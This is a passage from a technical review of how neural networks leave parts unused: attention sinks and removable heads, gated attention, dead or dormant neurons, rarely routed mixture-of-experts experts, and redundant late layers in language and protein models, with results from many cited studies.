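| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% |
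| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% |

So on MMLU, the sink-based score misses more than 7% of all heads. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage of the other scores, because the right-hand column uses whichever of the 11 did best for each model. But the layer-normalised output norm ranked first for 8 of the 14 models on MMLU and in the top three for 13, so it would be a good choice even without knowing the results in advance.

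The sink score measures attention to the first token, so it does badly when the sink is at another token. OLMo-2 models often have a second sink further along in the text, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. For the Instruct version of OLMo-2 7B, the sink score identified only 1.46% of heads as removable, compared with 19.54% for the output norm. To flag 15% of this model's heads, the researchers had to set the sink score threshold at 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA. The MMLU threshold would flag a head that gives the first token 8% of its attention, which is hardly using it as a sink. The output norm thresholds were closer together, at 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA.

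The comparison with randomly chosen heads matters because some of the 12% might be heads that any random choice would have included. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues plot this baseline as a curve without giving a percentage, so readers cannot subtract it from the 12%.

Results also varied widely around the averages. On MMLU, the best alternative score allowed the removal of 5.8% of heads in one Qwen model and 20.6% in one OLMo model. All three tests use multiple-choice questions, which the model answers in a single pass. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test longer writing, and they note that zeroing one wrongly chosen head there could ruin all the text that follows. The method also saves no computation in its current form, because the program must compute a head's output before measuring that output's length.

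### On for code, off for prose

A model that can lose 12% of its heads on each question may still need all of them, because the 12% can be different heads each time. Guo and colleagues found a clear example in Llama 2 7B. Head 25 in layer 16 (counting from zero) put most of its attention on the first token in passages from Wikipedia, but attended to other tokens in passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

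When they then set the head's output to zero, the model became clearly worse at predicting the GitHub text, but its predictions on Wikipedia barely changed. So the head is dormant on Wikipedia. According to Guo and colleagues, many heads in the model depend on context in this way, though the conditions that activate them are often harder to describe.

### Is the off state a waste?

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because they protect a model from over-mixing. Every active head adds content from other tokens to a token's vector, and after many layers the vectors of different tokens can become so similar that the information distinguishing them is lost. A head that puts nearly all its attention on a sink adds almost nothing, which limits this mixing.

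Researchers changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the vectors of the other tokens changed. The vectors changed much more when the researchers had removed the start marker, which usually serves as the attention sink. They also trained models of about 120 million weights on texts of different lengths. Hardly any sinks formed with texts of 128 tokens, but many formed with longer texts, where there are more tokens to mix. The models' prediction errors were similar.

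Larger models also use a larger share of their heads as sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the start marker at least 80% of their attention on average is 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Barbero and colleagues expected this because more layers and heads mean more mixing. But the 405B model has 16,128 heads, almost 16 times as many as the 8B model, and the same trend would appear if most of the extra heads had little to contribute. Comparing finished models cannot separate the two explanations.

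Removing the sink from a trained model can greatly increase its loss. In one of the small models, trained with a start marker always in first place, taking the marker away reduced the share of sink heads from 91% to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In another model, trained without a fixed marker, about 65% of the heads used whichever token came first as a sink, and the loss was 2.69 with a marker in front of the text and 2.70 without. A model can therefore depend completely on the sink token it trained with, even though a model trained without that token can use others instead.

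These results are good evidence that heads should be able to switch off, but weaker evidence for keeping heads that are always off. A head with zero output adds nothing to the residual stream, so deleting it would prevent over-mixing equally well. Over-mixing therefore explains why a head with nothing to add should stay off, but not why a model should have that head. A head like the one in Llama 2 is worth having because it is useful on other texts. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the start marker, which may matter to the whole model, and individual sink heads, some of which may be expendable.

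Some attention sinks contribute to a head's output instead of switching the head off. In transformers that process images, Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink. One has a value vector less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting that value to zero changed the model's final representation of the image very little. The other has a value vector of ordinary length and adds much the same vector to every position, which they call broadcasting. Setting that value to zero changed the final representation substantially. Replacing it with the sink's value from a different image did much less harm, so in the heads they tested, the broadcast vector was mostly the same from image to image. The two kinds have similar attention patterns, which is another reason to measure a head's output as well as where it attends.

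### Another way to do nothing

If heads use sinks because softmax gives them no other way to add almost nothing, then the sinks should disappear when heads have another way. Gated attention provides one. In the version that worked best for Qiu and colleagues, the model computes a gate for each head from the current token and applies it to the head's output, so the head can add almost nothing wherever it attends.

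Several versions of a 15-billion-weight model were each trained on 400 billion tokens. In the table, lower perplexity and higher MMLU scores are better.

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On each value, computed from the token it belongs to | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
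| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The attention sink almost vanished when each head had its own gate, and accuracy rose. Extra capacity does not explain the gain, because when Qiu and colleagues instead used the same number of additional weights to add 16 query heads per layer, perplexity fell only to 5.953 and the MMLU score dropped to 58.45.

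The gate in the last row never goes below 0.5, so it cannot switch a head off. The sink stayed almost as strong as before, as one would expect if sinks are substitutes for an off switch. Yet this gate achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity, and the shared gate achieved 85% of that improvement with 30% of the attention still on the first token. So the disappearance of sinks cannot be the main reason why gated models predict text better. Qiu and colleagues offer another reason, which is that the gate adds a nonlinearity between the matrix that produces a head's values and the matrix that writes its output. Without it, the two matrices are equivalent to one.

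Gating helped most on texts longer than those in training. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, models with and without gates scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens (79.77 and 79.50). After Qiu and colleagues extended the context of both models to 128,000 tokens without training at that length, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65. They suggest that the extension may disturb the attention pattern that sinks depend on.

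Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, separated the off switch from the gate's other effects in models of 10 million to 350 million weights. One variant adds only an off switch, in the form of an extra term in the softmax formula:

$$\alpha_{tt'} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{t''} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{t''})}.$$

The learned number $b$ acts like the score of an imaginary token whose value is zero, so the weights on the real tokens no longer have to add up to 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have this term. Wang also tested adding a gate on each value that can filter out unhelpful content. At 10 million parameters, $b$ lowered the loss by 0.0185 nats and the gate lowered it by another 0.0036. At 350 million, the gains were 0.0103 and 0.0089. Wang concludes that the gate matters about as much as $b$ at the larger size, but with three training runs per variant, the standard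 error on the 0.0103 is 0.0084, so their relative importance could easily be different.

An ordinary transformer trains badly if researchers suppress its extreme activations without providing a replacement. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) capped every number in the residual stream of a model with 2 billion weights. With a cap of 100, training broke down. A gated model trained even with a cap of 10, and its loss was only 0.003 higher than without the cap. In finished models, they found weaker sinks in Qwen3-Next, which has gates, and none on the real tokens in gpt-oss.

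Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026) did not reproduce the effect of gating in models of about one million weights. Those models are some 15,000 times smaller than the one in the table, so this is weak evidence about large models. But *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that, as expected, attention concentrates on the first token during training in ungated models and does so much less in gated ones.

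In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gating reduced off-switch sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Image classification accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.0%. Scores rose slightly on one test of labelling image regions and fell slightly on another.

Removing the sinks does not make the heads more active, and they are still off much of the time. In the best gated model of Qiu and colleagues, the average multiplier was 0.116, and many were close to 0. In Wang's models, the share of attention that went to the imaginary token grew with model size. However, researchers can no longer find the idle heads by measuring attention on the first token.

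## Neurons that never fire and experts that are rarely chosen

An attention head that is off still adds a small vector to the residual stream, whereas a ReLU neuron that is off outputs exactly zero. This makes idle neurons easy to count. It also means a neuron can get stuck, because it stops learning if it is off on all the training data.

### How a neuron dies

If $z = w \cdot x + b$ is a ReLU neuron's sum, $a$ is its output and $L$ is the loss, the gradient that training uses to adjust the neuron's weights is

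$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot x.$$

The middle factor is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Suppose a neuron has a single input between 0 and 4, a weight of 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires whenever the input is above 1. Then one oversized training step moves the bias to −5. The sum $z$ is now at most −1, so the output and the gradient are zero on every example, and no later step can move the weight or the bias back. According to *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), high learning rates and large negative biases make this more likely.

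The neuron can still recover if training changes the layer below so that the input sometimes reaches 6. It then fires again with its own weights unchanged. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that inactive ReLU neurons are common at individual training steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training.

### Silent neurons in the OPT models

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) gives the best-known count of neurons that never fire. It studied OPT, a family of language models with ReLU neurons and between 125 million and 66 billion weights, on a sample of over 20 million tokens. The sample included encyclopedia articles, program code, mathematics, legal texts and medical abstracts. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired, while in the second half of the network every neuron fired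 at least once. Larger models had a higher share of neurons that never fired, and their other neurons fired less often.

A neuron that is silent on 20 million tokens may only be rare. If it fires at random on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

For a neuron that fires once in 20 million tokens, that chance is 37%. Such a neuron would still fire about 5,000 times in a training set of 100 billion tokens, which might be enough to learn something.

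Voita and colleagues leave both possibilities open, but many of the working neurons in the early layers are very specialised. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that each detect one to five tokens, usually forms of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". A similar detector for a very rare word would look dead in most samples. Some other neurons fire only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text contains.

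### Dropping silent neurons during training

A model may be able to do without its silent neurons even if some of them do fire on rare occasions. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, tested this on a six-layer language model. At step 50,000 of a million, about 30% of its neurons output zero throughout a batch of 8,192 tokens. Wild and Anderson held those neurons at zero for the rest of training and found no statistical difference in accuracy. When they did the same to an equal share of neurons chosen at random, performance collapsed.

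Because 8,192 tokens is a tiny sample, the silent 30% probably included some neurons that fire only rarely. Removing those would hardly change average accuracy, since a neuron that fires on one token in 100,000 directly affects only that share of the predictions. So the experiment shows that the silent neurons were unimportant for ordinary text, but it provides little evidence about rare words.

Not firing very early in training doesn't reliably show that a neuron will stay unused. In the last layer, 12.2% of the neurons were off in the first batch but in use by the end. Use also varied greatly by layer. By the end of training, the first layer used 13.3% of its neurons on a batch, while the last layer used 95.6%.

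Wild and Anderson doubt that neurons die mainly by accident, because few switched off in the first 8,000 steps, which included the peak learning rate, and many did soon afterwards. But the learning rate did matter. When its peak was one third as high, the first layer ended up using 37.4% of its neurons.

They also trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as an earlier model had used. The new model left a similar share of its neurons idle and performed substantially worse, whereas it should have used nearly all of them if the earlier model's idle neurons had simply been surplus. They tentatively suggest that each layer can use only a certain fraction of its randomly initialised neurons, so a wider layer starts with more usable ones. The earlier model therefore needed its extra width at the start of training, even though it could do without the silent neurons after step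 50,000.

### Neurons with smooth activation functions

Most current language models do not use ReLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted of the gated designs that have largely replaced it, and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU block computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)W_{\text{down}}, \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z).$$

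SiLU is smooth, and for negative $z$ it gives a small negative number instead of zero. Its slope is zero at only one point, so a neuron with a negative sum can usually still learn. It may learn very slowly, though, because the slope can be tiny, such as about −0.0004 at $z = -10$.

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) counted dead neurons in only the first, middle and last blocks of each model. They counted a neuron with a smooth activation function as dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data. For ReLU neurons they used a stricter standard, which required the activation to be exactly zero. In the first block of OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, 23% of the neurons were dead. Among the models that use SiLU, the figure was 0.05% in Llama-2-7B, 0.02% in Mistral-7B and zero in two Qwen2.5 models.

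But smoothness alone does not explain the difference, because Phi-2 also uses a smooth function, GELU, and 21.5% of the neurons in its first block were dead. Part of the gap may come from the threshold for counting a neuron as dead. GELU turns a sum of −3 into −0.004, while SiLU turns it into −0.142. A neuron whose sum was −3 on every input would therefore count as dead in Phi-2 and alive in Llama, although it would carry no information in either model.

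Small negative activation values can also be useful. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron whose response to weak traces of the word "again" depends on a negative value of the activation function. Researchers who treat all negative values as "off" would miss this. Models with SwiGLU therefore probably lack the large number of silent neurons found in OPT, but counts based on a threshold around zero cannot rule out that many of their neurons are nearly constant.

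### Experts that get too little training

In mixture-of-experts models, whole blocks of neurons can go without training. Such a model replaces the single block of neurons in a layer with many separate blocks, called experts. A small learned component, the router, scores the experts for each token, and only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

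Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its weight from the router. Qwen3.5-397B runs 11 of 512 experts on each token, or about 2%, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Most experts are therefore off on any given token by design.

An expert that does not run gets no gradient from that token. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, write the average gradient of an expert as

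$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L = p_i \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{gradient} \mid \text{expert } i \text{ runs}\big],$$

where $p_i$ is how often the router selects it. If a layer runs 8 of its 64 experts per token and uses them equally, each learns from 125,000 of every million tokens. An expert with $p_i = 0.001$ learns from only 1,000. The popular experts meanwhile improve, and the router learns to select them even more. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) describes the result, routing collapse, as a model that always selects the same few experts and leaves the others without sufficient training.

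The usual remedy is load balancing, which adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_i f_i P_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the load of expert $i$ relative to an equal share, $P_i$ is its average router score, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two experts and each token goes to one of them. If each expert gets half the tokens and an average score of 0.5, the sum is $1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1$. If one expert gets 90% of the tokens and an average score of 0.8, the sum rises to $1.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 1.48$. Gradient descent then lowers the scores of the overloaded expert.

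A strong load-balancing penalty can make the model worse, because it may send tokens to less suitable experts. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) instead gives each expert an adjustable bias, which falls when the expert is overloaded and rises when it is underused. The bias affects which experts run but not the weights on their outputs. In one comparison, the busiest expert's load exceeded the average by 94% with the penalty and by 2.7% with the bias. Perplexity was almost the same (9.604 and 9.599).

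DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, relies mainly on such a bias, along with a small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the load stayed balanced throughout training. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that the bias works better with a small penalty than alone.

### How evenly large models use their experts

*A Replicate-and-Quantize Strategy for Plug-and-Play Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) finds that trained models use their experts unevenly even if training included load balancing. One reason, according to *CRAFT* (2026), is that a few words are extremely frequent and most are rare.

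*Patterns behind Chaos* (Yu, Guan et al., 2025) recorded which experts ran in DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 over more than 24,000 requests. In one layer of Llama 4, some experts ran over 16 times as often as the average. That layer runs one of 128 experts per token, so each of those experts handled at least an eighth of the tokens.

The popular experts changed with the subject and the language. On questions in Chinese, five or six experts in that layer were popular across subjects, but only two of them were also among the most popular for the same questions in English. An expert that looks idle on English text may therefore be dormant, like the head in Llama 2 that was active on code but inactive on Wikipedia.

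Models also differ in how unevenly they use experts within one subject. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal use,

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{E} P_j \ln(E P_j),$$

averaged over layers, where $P_j$ is expert $j$'s share of the load and $E$ is the number of experts. Equal use gives 0, and a model that used half of its experts equally and the rest never would score $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. On medical questions, Qwen3-235B scored 0.99, GLM-4.6 scored 0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31.

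By contrast, *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small "standing committee" of experts does most of the computation on every subject. In the layers it lists for three smaller models, two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the router's total weight. But the paper uses the router's scores at the last token of each question. If the questions all end with the same words, we should expect similar scores across subjects. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, suppressing the committee in any one of the three layers the paper highlights cut accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%, so these experts do matter. The experiment did not test the effect of suppressing randomly chosen experts instead, a gap the paper acknowledges.

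### Removing the less popular experts

Some models can lose half their experts and still do one kind of task well. *REAP the Experts* (2025) removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, and average accuracy fell by only 1.2% on coding tasks but by 5.9% on tasks that require using software tools. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) found no statistically detectable loss on the main coding test after removing half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Almost all the damage was to abilities other than coding. The best method for choosing experts in one model did significantly worse in the other.

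How often an expert runs is a poor guide to whether it can be removed. An expert that runs on one token in a thousand may hold knowledge stored nowhere else in the model. In *REAP the Experts*, removing half of the experts based on frequency alone sharply reduced quality, and the better methods also considered the experts' outputs. He et al. kept the top 75% of experts, with frequency as the default ranking, and performance still fell by more than 10%.

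The losses are also larger on broad tests. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) disabled a random quarter of the experts in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. Its score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, fell from 54.2% to between 39.9% and 43.6%. With half of the experts disabled, it scored between 24.0% and 27.4%, about the same as guessing. OLMoE therefore needs most of its experts for MMLU, even though it runs only 8 of the 64 on each token.

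### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards for its actions. As its behaviour changes, it encounters different situations, so a neuron that is useless now may be needed later.

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of neurons with little or no activation grows as deep reinforcement learning agents train. This happened with a variety of algorithms and tasks, and more training updates made it worse. Each neuron's score is the average size of its output divided by the average for its layer, much like the layer-normalised output norm for heads. A neuron counts as dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. Unlike a dormant attention head or expert, a dormant neuron need not be active on other inputs. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity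 Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that whether a neuron counts as dormant depends on both the threshold and the sample of inputs.

Agents with many dormant neurons also adapt less well to new tasks, a problem called plasticity loss. Sokar and colleagues proposed ReDo, which periodically finds and recycles dormant neurons. It greatly reduces their number but does not eliminate them. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes a later method that chooses which neurons to reset based on the size of their gradients, a more direct measure of whether they are still learning.

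According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is unclear whether dormant neurons cause plasticity loss or only accompany it. The survey also describes a fault that a low-activation score would miss. If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is positive on every input, the neuron outputs that sum unchanged and adds no nonlinearity, however large its output.

A larger network does not necessarily give an agent more usable neurons. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large dense networks developed more dormant neurons and much smaller gradients late in training. Large sparse networks, which lack many of the connections, largely avoided both problems and kept learning without resets.

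### A network with no neurons to spare

Very small networks can be quite different. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published AlgZoo, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One of them, a recurrent network with 16 ReLU neurons, reads ten numbers in turn and must give the position of the second-largest. It has 432 weights (16 for the input, 256 between the neurons and 160 for the output) and is right 95.3% of the time.

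An analyst who attempted ARC's challenge to explain this network reported that almost every ablation hurt its accuracy dramatically and that it used all its neurons. This is an informal observation about a single network. If the ablations set neurons to zero, they may have introduced errors that carried through the ten steps and caused some of the lost accuracy. The result is still plausible given the network's size, since ARC's hand-built solution to the same task needs 22 neurons to reach 99%, more than the trained network has.

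## Layers that barely change the result

A whole layer goes unused if it passes its input on almost unchanged. Highway networks, a design from 2015, made this easy to test, because each of their layers has gates that set how much of the input it transforms and how much it copies. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, write the layer as

$$y = H(x) \odot T(x) + x \odot (1 - T(x)),$$

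where $H(x)$ is what an ordinary layer would compute and $T(x)$ is the gate. Where the gate is 0, the layer copies its input. They started training with the gates almost closed, so that at first every layer did little more than copy. This allowed them to train networks of 100 layers, a depth at which networks without gates did much worse than at 10 or 20.

The researchers closed all the gates of one layer at a time in two trained 50-layer networks to test whether the layers had learned to do more than copy. In the network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, closing any one of the early layers raised the error significantly, but closing any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. They estimate that about 60% of the layers contributed nothing to the result. In the network for CIFAR-100, a harder set of object pictures, closing any one of the first 40 or so layers noticeably worsened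 performance.

So the network with the harder task used more of its layers. But the evidence comes from only one network per task, and closing one layer at a time would miss layers that could replace each other. Srivastava and colleagues also measured the error on the training images, so some of the 40 layers may have helped the network memorise those images. Most gates in the CIFAR-100 network were active on average, but only a few opened for any given image, and which ones opened depended on the image.

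### What each layer adds in Llama 3.1 70B

Predicting text is much harder than recognising digits, so one might expect language models to use all their layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, with ten school mathematics problems as input. They first compared the length of each layer's addition with the length of the residual stream it is added to:

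$$r_l = \frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}.$$

This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model and then dropped sharply, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

The direction of the additions changed at the same place. An addition at right angles to the stream puts in something new, one pointing against the stream erases part of it, and one pointing along the stream strengthens what is already in it. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half erased part of the stream, and from the middle on they strengthened it.

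A small addition can still change the answer. If the two leading candidates for the next word score 10.1 and 10.0, adding 0.2 to the second reverses their order. Csordás and colleagues therefore also skipped layers, one at a time, and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later additions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers mattered as much to the model's output as the early ones.

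They then measured how much each layer affects future tokens, which can attend to what the layer computed for earlier ones. They skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain position and recorded the effect only on tokens after that position. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had hardly any effect on those later tokens, except for some layers at the very top.

The second half is therefore still used to adjust the prediction for the current token. Its layers do this mostly independently of each other, and later tokens make little use of the results. Findings from a method called the logit lens support this. The method applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see which words the model would predict if it stopped there. The top five words began to match the final top five from about the middle of the model.

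Ten problems is a small sample. But Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over all tokens and problems instead of the average, so a late layer that mattered for even one token would have stood out.

### Harder problems do not use more layers

A layer can only use what earlier layers have already computed. If a model works out $(3 + 4) \times 5$ in a single pass, it has to add in one layer and multiply in a later one. Problems with more steps should therefore depend more on late layers.

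Csordás and colleagues summarise where the important layers are with a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. For three layers with effects of 2, 1 and 1, the score is $(2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75$. With effects of 1, 1 and 2, it is 2.25. They calculated it for mathematics problems at several levels of difficulty and for questions that chain together several facts, with 20 examples per level. The score did not rise with the difficulty of the problem or the number of facts.

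Another test replaced a single token's vector with an average at one layer, to find how deep into the model that token was still needed. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model, including those for the last steps. If the model had solved the problem in order, it would have needed the later numbers in deeper layers than the earlier ones.

This pattern may come from training rather than from the transformer architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics alone, later steps of a problem used later layers. This effect was stronger in a model that reuses its layers and in models that did not have to predict the wording of the questions. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of data mostly did not produce this effect. These comparisons use only a few example problems.

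*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the work to 12 models of the Qwen-2.5 family. Effective depth is an estimate of how many layers do computation that later layers or the final answer depend on. One of the paper's measures is the layer at which additions switch from erasing to strengthening. The table gives that layer's position as a share of all layers, for the base models and for versions that DeepSeek trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The two smallest base models are specialised in mathematics.

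| Model | Layers | Everyday situations | School maths | Competition maths | Competition maths, after reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 64% |
| 7B | 28 | 61% | 43% | 61% | 61% |
| 14B | 48 | 58% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 32B | 64 | 69% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Reasoning training barely changed the share of layers on each side of the switch, although it makes models much better at such problems. Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from writing more text rather than from deeper computation for each token. Models did not use more layers on competition problems than on school problems, except for the 7B model, whose figure for school problems looks like an outlier. The share also changed little with model size, so larger models have more layers on both sides of the switch.

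The percentages are less reliable than the comparisons. Another of Hu and colleagues' measures uses the first layer at which the top five words from the logit lens overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. By that measure, the 32B model's effective depth on everyday situations is 97%, compared with 69% in the table. By a third measure, one small model had an effective depth of 7% on school problems and 89% on competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

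### Many layers making the same correction

Csordás and colleagues tested whether a deeper model uses its extra layers for new computation. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors inside Qwen 2.5 14B from those inside the independently trained 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the small model best predicted the middle of the large one. If the large model had used its extra layers for something new, the small model should have predicted those layers badly. The large model seems to do much the same computation as the small one, in smaller steps spread over more layers.

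*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of these steps in the Pythia language models. In the 410-million-weight version, the middle layers each turned the residual stream by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. The average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so a model with twice as many layers turned the stream about half as far at each layer.

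They then fitted a formula to the losses of about 200 models from an earlier study of scaling, called Chinchilla:

$$L = L_0 + c_1 m^{-p} + c_2\, \ell^{-q} + c_3 D^{-r}.$$

Here $m$ is the length of the model's vectors, $\ell$ is the number of layers and $D$ is the amount of training data. The measured exponent for depth, $q$, was $1.2 \pm 0.3$, consistent with 1. With an exponent of 1, if limited depth adds 0.20 to the loss at 16 layers, it adds 0.10 at 32 layers and 0.05 at 64.

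Liu and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers makes a rough estimate of the same correction and adds $1/\ell$ of that estimate to the stream. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error of the sum shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Close to the best answer, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to these errors shrinks like $1/\ell$.

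Another possible explanation is that the layers follow a smooth path in ever finer steps. To compare the two, Liu and colleagues trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a larger one of 128. When the large network applied the same layer over and over, which produces a smooth path, the exponent rose to about 3 after enough training. When its layers were unrelated, the exponent stayed near 1, as in the language models. The directions of neighbouring steps were also weakly related in both the small networks and the language models. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same exponent.

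If a model averages estimates from its middle layers, each layer helps but is redundant, which would explain why the model can lose almost any one of them with little effect. Leaving one estimate out of an average of 32 raises the squared error from 1/32 to 1/31 of a single estimate's, or by about 3%.

### The same pattern in protein models

Protein models show a similar pattern. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, examined 26 models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, while others fill in hidden amino acids anywhere in the sequence. Skipping an early layer usually changed what later layers computed much more than skipping a late one did. In the ESM2 family, this difference grew with model size, and in the largest model, with 15 billion weights, many layers in the second half had little effect on those after them.

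The researchers also tested how well each layer's output predicts the effects of mutations, using 217 sets of laboratory measurements. The larger ESM2 models reached strong results by the middle layers and improved little after that. So next-word prediction is not the cause of the pattern, or at least not the only one.

ESM3 was the exception. Its predictions of mutation effects hardly improved until after the first 60% of its layers. ESM3 works with both the sequence and the three-dimensional structure of a protein. Its vectors for a protein's sequence and structure were very similar through those first layers and then diverged. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form and the later layers do the main computation.

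### How the residual stream outgrows its layers

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) use "curse of depth" to mean the weak contribution of late layers. They removed one layer at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B and tested each model on MMLU. Many layers beyond the 18th could be removed this way with minimal loss. Csordás and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Gromov et al. removed half of a model's layers, which had little effect on MMLU but damaged performance on mathematics, the kind of loss that multiple-choice tests tend to hide.

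Sun and colleagues blame the position of a step called normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current language models normalise the stream just before each block of heads or neurons reads it, and leave the stream itself alone:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)).$$

With pre-layer normalisation, every block gets an input of the same size, so at the start of training all blocks add vectors of about the same length. The residual stream, however, keeps growing with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if each of $L$ layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the stream reaches a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, because the squared lengths add up on average.

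After 4 layers the stream has length 2, and adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by about 27 degrees. After 64 layers the length is 8, and the same addition turns it by only 7 degrees. For a late layer to have as much influence as an early one, its output has to grow along with the stream. Training can increase the layer's weights to achieve this, but most training also includes weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Larger outputs also make the stream grow faster for the layers that follow. If every layer added a perpendicular vector as long as the stream, the stream's squared length would double at each layer.

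The growth also affects how a layer responds to changes in its input. The derivative of a pre-normalised layer is

$$\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l} = I + \frac{\partial f_l}{\partial\, \text{Norm}(h_l)} \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{Norm}(h_l)}{\partial h_l}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the copy of the stream that passes straight through. Normalising divides the stream by its size $\sigma_l$, so the last factor shrinks like $1/\sigma_l$. Unless $f_l$ becomes steeper to compensate, the derivative approaches $I$ as the stream grows, and changes to the stream pass through the layer almost unaltered.

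For a stack of layers, Sun and colleagues derive the bound

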